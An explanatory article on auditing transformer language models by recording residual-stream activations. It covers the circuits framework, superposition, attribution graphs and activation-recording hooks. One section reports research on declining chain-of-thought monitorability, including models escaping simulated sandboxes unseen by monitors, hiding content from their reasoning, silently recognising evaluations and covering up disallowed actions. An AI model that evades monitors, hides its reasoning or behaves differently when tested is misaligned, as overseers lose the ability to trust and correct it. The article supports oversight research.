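# Auditing transformers by recording residual-stream activations

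## What is the residual stream, and what does auditing it mean?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly every large language model, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An auditor can copy the vectors while the model runs and search the copies for states that the model's text does not show, such as one that represents the input as a possible test.

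### One token's path through the model

The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, processes the prompt "The capital of France is" as five tokens, one per word. It has a table with a row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. For the last token, "is", the model looks up the matching row and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the prompt. The result is the embedding vector. Its length, here 768, is the model's width, usually written d. Larger models have widths of several thousand or more.

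The vector then passes through 12 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, so that something the model computed at "France" can reach "is". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same width d, and the model adds it, number by number, to the sum so far:

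h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after l layers, and h(0) is the embedding. In a made-up example with width 3, h(0) is (1.0, 0.0, −0.5), the first layer's attention output is (0.2, 0.5, 0.0), and its MLP output is (−0.1, 0.0, 0.7). Adding the three vectors gives h(1), which is (1.1, 0.5, 0.2). The short formula omits that, in most models, the MLP takes its input after the attention output has been added to the sum, and both parts work from a rescaled copy of the vector while the sum itself is not rescaled.

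After the twelfth layer, the model rescales h(12) and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives 50,257 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "Paris", and appends it to the text. The process then repeats, starting from the embedding of "Paris".

The hidden state after layer l, written h(l), is the full sum at one token position once layer l has added both its attention output and its MLP output. The term doesn't refer to either output alone, or to the sum after only the first has been added. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and therefore 13 hidden states per token, counting the embedding. Much software numbers layers from zero, so "layer 5" may well mean h(6). "Activation" is a broader term for any vector the model computes at a given point for a given token. Because a hidden state is a sum,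 researchers can in principle split it into the contributions that made it up.

The hidden states for a whole text form a grid, with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. For the five-word prompt, the grid holds 65 vectors. An auditor can follow the vectors across layers or across tokens, and papers use the term "hidden-state trajectory" for both, which causes confusion.

A trajectory across layers follows one token's activations from h(0) to the last layer. It covers the computation behind a single next-token prediction, so an auditor can use it to find, for example, the layer at which information about Paris first appears at "is". A trajectory across tokens stays at one layer and moves along the text, which helps with questions about when something happened. For example, an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by running commands and calling tools) may produce tens of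 thousands of tokens, and an auditor may want to know where in them the agent began to treat the task as a test. But a trajectory across tokens also reflects the text that users and tools add, so a sudden jump may mean only that the agent opened a new file.

### Auditing and monitoring

Auditing means investigating a model, or a record of something it did, to find out what happened and why. Monitoring means checking a model while it works, when people can still act on an alert. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight by time: people audit models before deployment, monitor them during operation and investigate incidents afterward. Examining a model before release and investigating an incident require much the same methods, so "auditing" can reasonably cover both.

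In practice, an auditor has more time than a monitor. An auditor can spend a week on a stored episode, rerun the prompt with one sentence changed, and compare several methods on every layer, while a monitor has to reach a verdict before the agent's next command takes effect. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use a second frontier model to monitor the first, reading both its actions and the text in which it plans them. How well this works depends partly on the system being monitored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

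Hidden states can be used for monitoring or auditing. A small classifier is a monitor when it scores the residual stream during deployment, and an audit tool when it scores stored vectors after an incident. An error in an audit takes up an investigator's afternoon instead of interrupting a customer's work.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose that a detector gives every episode a score, and that its operators flag whatever scores above some threshold. They try it on 100 harmful episodes and 1,000 harmless ones:

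| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless episodes | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful episodes that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless episodes that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The chance that a particular flag is correct also depends on how common harm is. In the test set, 80 of the 130 flags were correct. If the same detector ran on 100,000 real episodes, 10 of them harmful, it would catch about 8 of the harmful ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A 5% false-positive rate may be tolerable in an audit of a few hundred transcripts, but in a busy monitoring system it would produce more false alarms than the staff could review.

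Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

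A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that monitoring needs. Suppose three harmful episodes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a harmful episode with a harmless one, and the harmful episode scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. But an operator who can accept no false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.8, where the detector catches only one of the three harmful episodes.

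### Why auditors want internal evidence

Until recently, much of the evidence about what a model was doing came from its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The transformer's design helps explain why that text was worth reading. Attention carries information from one position to later ones, but only into a higher layer. Information can return to the bottom of the stack only through a token that the model writes. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to pass through text, where a person or another model can follow it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

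For a while, chain-of-thought monitoring seemed to be holding up. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that most frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. The paper also pointed out that developers could run a smaller model with more written reasoning in place of a larger one with less, and get the same capability with better monitorability, for a bigger computing bill.

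The evidence from late 2026 is much less reassuring. AISI's technical report of December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), tracked the properties that monitoring depends on across the institute's pre-deployment tests. It found many of them weakening, some faster than the team had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, gives the main figures.

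One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty. Written working was informative because models needed it to solve hard problems, and these results show that Astra needs it much less than the earlier models did. They do not show that Astra skips its working whenever it could.

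AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models explicitly instructed to do this and has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%. As 凤凰网科技 explains, these percentages leave out runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of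 its runs. Counting those, roughly 16 runs in 100 ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The 45% therefore measures how often a model that is already trying to escape gets past a monitor that sees only its actions, and is weak evidence of how often a released model would try.

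The finding most relevant to auditors' own work is that models can suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. If a model behaves well partly because it has spotted the test, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. An auditor who has only the text can detect the suspicion only when the model writes it down.

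AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign of the trends reversing on their own. Developers mostly agree in their own reports. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant drop for GPT-6 Astra. There is also some contrary evidence. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, their reasoning stayed transparent, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself.

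Why this is happening is only partly clear. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including chief scientist Pachocki (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. This is in tension with the reassuring result of December 2025, but both can be true, since the earlier work measured monitorability and the later work measured an ability that could undermine it. The researchers call their proxies imperfect but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through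 their written reasoning as they scale.

People disagree about whether developers are also making design choices that speed this up. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the news site The Information tied Astra's performance to a new technique that may have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes that account, saying that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did but that nobody intended this.

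In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's researchers have grown more concerned that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less, because models do more of their thinking without verbalizing it. The example is again Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic found much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that methods for inspecting activations directly are therefore more urgently needed. Lindsey's team specializes in inspecting activations and can be expected to favor such methods, but AISI's mathematics test found the same kind of change in a competitor's model.

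Activations sometimes contain information that the model's text omits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates residual-stream vectors into sentences. The researchers used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings with independent methods. They needed a translation because a hidden state is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers, and no single number stands for "this is a test".

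## How does the circuits framework explain what the stream carries?

The numbers in a hidden state have no labels, but each is a sum, and someone with the model's weights can work out what each part of the model added. The method comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried to recover a small transformer's algorithm from its weights, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

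The models in the paper had at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because the team had made much less progress with MLPs. The framework therefore covers attention much more completely than the rest of a transformer.

### A channel between layers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in the smallest GPT-2. Each head or MLP starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call reading. It finishes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream, which they call writing. The stream itself does no computing. A vector that layer 2 writes is still part of the sum at layer 9 unless some component has canceled it, so layer 9 can read it directly.

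The weights determine how strong such a connection is. The earlier component writes to the stream with a matrix W_out, and the later one reads from it with a matrix W_in. Their product, W_in · W_out, describes how much of the earlier output the later component picks up. The paper's term for these products is "virtual weights", because they appear nowhere in the model's code. In a stream of width 3, a head that writes only along (1, 0, 0) has no direct effect on a component that reads only along (0, 1, 1), because the dot product of the two directions is zero.

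Different pairs of components can thus use different parts of the same stream. There is a lot of room for this, since a head usually works with vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, while the stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands. But the stream is still crowded, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons (internal units) as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written to the stream, so for every stream dimension there are about 100 neurons in earlier layers and about 100 more in later ones. Elhage and colleagues expected vectors at such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret, so they mostly studied the connections between components instead of the sum itself. An auditor who has only stored hidden states can't study those connections.

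### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it copies from them.

When a head works at position i, it computes a score for every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j)

Here x(i) is the stream vector at position i, and W_QK is the product of two learned matrices, one that forms a "query" from the current position and one that forms a "key" from the other position. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j), which add up to 1. The head then writes a weighted sum to the stream:

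output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j)

W_OV is also a product of two matrices, one that extracts information from the source vector and one that adds it to the stream at the destination.

In the earlier prompt "The capital of France is", suppose one head, working at "is", scores "France" 3, "capital" 1 and the other three tokens 0. Softmax then gives "France" 78% of the attention, "capital" 11% and the others 4% each, so the head writes mostly what W_OV extracts from the vector at "France". That might be the country's identity, but a head with the same attention weights and a different W_OV could copy the fact that the word is a noun. In the smallest GPT-2, W_OV passes 768 numbers through a bottleneck of 64, so a head can copy only a fraction of what the source vector contains.

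Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model once, saving all its attention weights, and running it again with the weights fixed at those values. If the model has only attention layers and normalization is set aside, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing where to attend.

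### Following paths from token to prediction

With the attention weights fixed, one can multiply out the whole model the way one multiplies out brackets in algebra. The paper's name for this is path expansion. For a model with one attention layer, the scores for the next token at position i are

scores(i) = W_U · W_E · t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · W_U · W_OV,ₕ · W_E · t(j)

where t(i) picks out the token at position i, W_E is the embedding table, W_U is the output matrix and h runs over the heads. The first term is the path that bypasses every head. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms runs through one head and links an earlier token to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a one-layer model is a table of word pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", each made of an earlier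 token, the current token and a candidate for the next one.

These tables can explain particular mistakes. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at". Its OV circuit then raises both "mind" and "bay", since what it copies from "keep" does not depend on the current word. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers often found such errors in the weights. They call these errors bugs, though they suspect that the arrangement helps the model overall.

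With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table of a single head has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read in full. Each extra layer also multiplies the number of paths. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 paths through one attention layer, 169 through two, and more than 23 trillion through twelve. MLPs make the analysis harder still because they are not linear, so the matrices cannot be multiplied through them.

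A second layer adds composition, meaning that its heads can use what the first layer's heads wrote. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a document mentions "Marta Quill" and "Marta" appears again some pages later. A first-layer head attends from "Quill" to the token before it and writes a vector at "Quill" that means roughly "the previous token was Marta". At the second "Marta", the induction head in layer two forms a query for positions that follow a "Marta". The key at "Quill" matches, so the head attends to that position, and its OV circuit copies "Quill" by raising that token's score as the next word.

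The mechanism works even for names the model has never seen in training, because neither head relies on stored information about Marta Quill. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers and explain much of how these small models learn from their context. Part of the hidden state at "Quill" is about "Marta", so auditors should be aware that a vector recorded at one token may well describe a different one.

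### Dividing a score among components

The simplest use of the additive structure is to ask which components produced a particular prediction. A token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's row of the output matrix. Call this row the token's output direction, u. If the final state is the sum of an embedding e, one head's output a and one MLP's output m, then the token's score is

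u · (e + a + m) = u · e + u · a + u · m

Each term on the right is one component's contribution. Researchers call the method direct logit attribution, a logit being a score before softmax.

In three dimensions, let the embedding be (1, 0, 0), the head's output (0, 2, 0), the MLP's output (0, −1, 1) and the output direction (0, 1, 1). The final state is (1, 1, 1) and the score is 2. The embedding contributes 0, the head 2 and the MLP 0. The MLP changes the state, but its effects on the score cancel. It lowers the score by 1 by removing half of what the head wrote in the second coordinate, and raises it by 1 by writing to the third.

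Normalization, the rescaling before the output matrix, complicates this. Many models divide the final state by the root mean square of its coordinates. For (1, 1, 1) that number is exactly 1, so the score stays at 2. The contributions add up correctly only if the auditor fixes the divisor at its value from the actual run. Anyone who deletes a component and lets the model compute a new divisor gets different results:

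| Component | Output | Contribution, divisor fixed | Score after deletion, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.45 |
| Attention head | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| MLP | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 1.55 |

The embedding contributes nothing to the score, but removing it raises the score to 2.45 because the remaining vector is shorter and the model divides it by a smaller number. The table also holds the other outputs fixed when one is removed. In a real model, removing the head would change the output of an MLP that reads from it.

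Researchers often work with the difference between two tokens' output directions, such as "Paris" minus "London". Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a component that adds 2 to every token's score has no effect on the prediction.

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the score, so it can miss components that contribute through later ones. In the Marta Quill example, the first-layer head made the prediction possible, but the method may give it a contribution close to zero because its output affects the score only through the second-layer head.

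### Features and superposition

Knowing that head 7 in layer 9 wrote a certain vector doesn't explain what the vector means. The architecture gives no reason to expect each coordinate to have a meaning of its own, such as coordinate 412 being high whenever the text is in French. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, every coordinate would hold a different number but the model would behave exactly as before. They describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

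Researchers look for features, properties that the model represents as directions. A feature's strength is the dot product of the hidden state and the feature's direction. The 2021 framework was written in terms of tokens and weight matrices. Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, has since revisited it "with the Language of Features" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This works because few features are active at once. The directions are harder to separate than they would be if the model had no more features than dimensions, since each feature could then have a direction at right angles to all the others.

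A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features, A, B and C, at angles of 120 degrees. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is active, with strength 1, the activation's dot product is 1 with A and −0.5 with each of the others, so a component that ignores negative values correctly detects only A. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the dot product with each is only 0.5, because the two features partly mask each other. The first coordinate alone can't distinguish B from C, since a value of −0.5 fits both equally well. Interference shrinks as the width grows. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions increases exponentially with the width.

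Whether real networks use superposition is less settled than it was. For years, researchers cited as evidence neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 and presented as superposition. In Cammarata's view, architectural problems and weak tools made neurons look tangled, and most remaining mixtures arise when a neuron expands to detect related features. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself" as well.

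Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the exact numbers depend on what counts as a single job. A companion post from Goodfire reports that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token, raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, calls the work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether it applies to those labs' unpublished architectures. OpenAI has held talks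 with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Even if Cammarata is right, the residual stream is still hard to read. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units. Stream coordinates are not, because one could rotate the stream without changing the model, which is not true of the neurons. A hidden state also mixes the outputs of all the neurons below it. If the finding holds, auditors would have a reason to record neuron activations alongside the stream.

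### Where the additive picture breaks down

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", and many people have taken this to mean more than it does. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, examines what the stream is linear in. The stream is linear in the layers' outputs because it is, by construction, their sum. But each output depends nonlinearly on the stream below it, so the final hidden state is not a linear function of the input, or even of the previous layer.

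Suppose someone adds 1 to a coordinate x, and a later MLP adds max(0, x − 1) to the same coordinate. The final value rises by 1 if x was originally 0, but by 2 if x was originally 1. In a real model, the change also passes through normalization and through attention at later positions, and there is no simple formula for the result. The note also points out that the trivial kind of linearity doesn't require residual connections. Without them, each layer's state is still a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

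The note also objects that an MLP's write isn't linear even in the MLP's own neurons. This objection applies only to models with a normalization step after the MLP's last matrix, which GPT-2 lacks. The note's main argument holds with or without that step. It is relevant to methods such as steering, which adds a vector to the stream to change behavior, and the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last. Both methods often give useful results, perhaps because training with residual connections favors functions for which additive changes work. The note recommends judging the methods by those results and not citing the architecture as evidence for them.

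Later layers can also erase what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they write the negative of what they read. Some heads that attend mainly to the current token do something similar. The researchers compared this to memory management, which frees space for later layers, and thought it might happen only in some contexts. A feature can therefore be strong at layer 10, affect what layer 12 writes and be gone by layer 20, so an auditor who recorded only layer 20 would miss it.

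In some models, the plain sum of the recorded outputs does not equal the final state. Google's open-weight Gemma 4, for example, rescales the running sum itself as well as the copies that its components read. If the model in the three-dimensional example halved the stream between the head and the MLP, the final state before normalization would be (0.5, 0, 1) instead of (1, 1, 1), and the score would be 1 instead of 2. The decomposition still works if the auditor multiplies each output by all the rescalings that come after it.

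Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, recorded attention outputs, MLP outputs and the stream separately in five models, including the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, "without assuming that they add up". Where they could not verify what a component's output meant, they marked it as missing. They also allowed for layers that move information between positions without softmax attention, because the QK formula does not apply to those layers as it stands.

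### Attribution graphs

Path expansion gave exact answers for toy models but did not extend to MLPs, so researchers now approximate the MLPs. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method for tracing the step-by-step computation behind a model's response to a single prompt, along with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal mechanisms. Each trace produces an attribution graph.

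To make an attribution graph, researchers first train transcoders, networks that each learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any token. They then run the prompt and fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at the values from that run, as in the 2021 thought experiment. With those values fixed and the transcoders in place of the MLPs, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the prompt's tokens. The calculation is the same as in direct logit attribution, except that it also covers features in the middle of the model. The graph represents whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce as separate error nodes. The researchers then delete weak connections until the graph is small enough to read.

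In a made-up example, the prompt is "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the", and the model answers "yen". The graph might contain a "Japan" feature with an input of 3.0, of which 2.4 came from a "Kyoto" feature, 0.4 from "country" and 0.2 from an error term. The "Japan" feature and a "currency" feature would both connect strongly to "yen". The graph would therefore recover an intermediate step, "Japan", that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

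An attribution graph describes one prompt, and the stand-ins may reach the right output by a different route from the model's own. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing a feature in the real model and checking whether the behavior changes as the graph predicts. The connections may help them choose which features to test. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behavior. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

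Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap. The graph can show that a head carried information from "Kyoto" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Kyoto". *Tracing Feature Circuits*, by the independent researcher nuppal (2026), fills this gap in GPT-2 with extra transcoders for queries and keys. Each transcoder describes a token with about 10 to 20 active features. The goal is to reconstruct every head's attention scores from these features, so that one could trace a head's attention to a token back to a pair of features.

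### How much reverse-engineering does an audit need?

The original hope was to understand whole models in this way, but two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from complete reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". Neel Nanda was also the second author of the 2021 framework.

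Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability's useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single vector associated with evaluation awareness and exposed misbehavior that ordinary tests had missed, without having to map the model first. Nanda's team now grounds its projects in proxy tasks, whose measurable results bear on a real safety goal. They recommend that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and design new ones only when those have failed.

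The advice comes partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved their technical scores, but didn't learn much about what they were good for. Nanda and colleagues do not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and they say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

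Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey describes its earlier agenda as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favors work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing number of real incidents, including cyber exploits against people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The new priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't verbalize and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. The team still does some basic science, but it now studies model cognition at several levels of abstraction rather than only through circuits.

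Critics of the pragmatic turn have two main complaints. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that demanding near-term results steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and have uses nobody can predict. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when resource-intensive interpretability methods compete on safety metrics with simpler methods that only read the model's text, the work that survives is whatever scores best, whether or not anyone understands the model better. That post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences. No one can trace which part of the activation produced a given sentence, and the sentence may be false. Cammarata's essay raises a different challenge. If most neurons already have one understandable function, reverse-engineering may be much more feasible than either team assumes.

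How much an auditor needs to understand depends on what they want to conclude. To show that a model represented its task as a test in one episode, an auditor may only need to find one direction that tracks this property and check that it affects the model's behavior. Showing that a model has no hidden objective would require accounting for everything in the stream that could influence its behavior. Attribution graphs are far from sufficient for this because each covers a single prompt and leaves part of the computation in its error terms.

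## How do hooks record the stream, and what can they get wrong?

A model normally discards its hidden states once later layers have used them, so an auditor has to copy them during the run. The usual tool is a forward hook, a function that runs each time a chosen part of the model finishes its computation. PyTorch, the library most open models are written in, gives the hook the input and output of that part. The hook can save a copy of the output. Researchers also use hooks to replace the output, either to steer a model or to delete one of its components.

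### A recording step by step

This program saves the last prompt token's hidden state after each of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
saved, handles = {}, []

def make_hook(layer):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
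        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        saved[layer] = h[:, -1, :].detach().cpu().clone()
    return hook

for i, block in enumerate(model.transformer.h):
    handles.append(block.register_forward_hook(make_hook(i + 1)))

try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt"))
finally:
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
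```

The first loop registers one hook per layer. `make_hook` builds a separate function for each layer and stores that layer's number in it. If the hooks used the loop variable `i` directly, Python would look up its value only when they ran, after the loop had ended, so all 12 would save their activations under the same number.

As the model runs, each hook fires when its layer finishes. The layer's output here has shape 1 × 5 × 768 (prompts × token positions × stream width), and `h[:, -1, :]` selects the last position. `detach` separates this slice from the records PyTorch keeps for training, which can fill a GPU's memory, but it is only a precaution here because `no_grad` already turns those records off. `clone` copies the slice into its own memory, because the model may reuse the original's. The last lines remove the hooks, which would otherwise fire on every later run.

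The hooks record 12 vectors, h(1) to h(12). Recording the embedding, h(0), requires another hook that runs before the first layer. The hook function has no return statement because PyTorch would replace the layer's output with any returned value.

It is easy to pick the wrong position when several prompts run together, because the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If "The capital of France is" shares a batch with an eight-token prompt and the padding goes on the right, position −1 is the third padding token, and the program saves that token's vector instead of the one at "is". Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad avoid this by finding the last real token with the attention mask, which marks which tokens are real.

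When the model writes text, the hooks run once for the whole prompt and then once for each new token fed back into the model. The program above would overwrite its record each time, so an auditor who wants a trajectory across tokens has to append each new record. If GPT-2 writes three tokens after the five-token prompt, there are hidden states for only seven of the eight tokens, since the last one is never fed back in. A test of whether the model's states reveal its answer in advance must use the state at "is", which produces the prediction "Paris", and not the state at "Paris", which already depends on the answer.

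A recording hook should not change the model's behavior, which is easy to check. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad ran three checkpoints of the open model Apertus 1.0 with hooks enabled, disabled and removed, and got bit-identical scores and output tokens each time. They also tested whether the change in the stream across each layer matched the sum of the recorded attention and MLP outputs. In four models, the largest relative mismatch was between 0.011 and 0.042. In Gemma 4 it was 14.7, which is consistent with that model's rescaling of the running sum. In a model without such rescaling, a mismatch that large would suggest that the hooks had captured the wrong tensors.

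### Named hook points

PyTorch hooks attach to modules, the building blocks of the model's code, and can access only a module's inputs and outputs. The stream between a layer's attention and its MLP is usually neither the input nor the output of the whole layer. In GPT-2, a hook can still record it as the input to the normalization module before the MLP, but finding the right module requires knowing each model's code.

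TransformerLens, a widely used research library, instead places small modules called hook points inside the model. Each has a fixed name and passes its input through unchanged. Three of them cover the residual stream in each layer, which the library calls a block. The values below come from the earlier width-3 example, in which attention adds (0.2, 0.5, 0.0) and the MLP adds (−0.1, 0.0, 0.7):

| Hook point | Contents | Value |
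|---|---|---|
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | The stream entering the block, h(0) | (1.0, 0.0, −0.5) |
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_mid` | The stream after attention and before the MLP | (1.2, 0.5, −0.5) |
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | The stream leaving the block, h(1) | (1.1, 0.5, 0.2) |

In this numbering, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is h(6), the same vector as `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`.

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the output scores and every activation, stored by name. A filter limits the cache to chosen hook points, which saves memory. The library removes hooks added for a single run when the run ends, but hooks added by hand stay until the user clears them. The library's newer default interface names the output of block 5 `blocks.5.hook_out`, so an older script that looks for `hook_resid_post` needs a compatibility mode.

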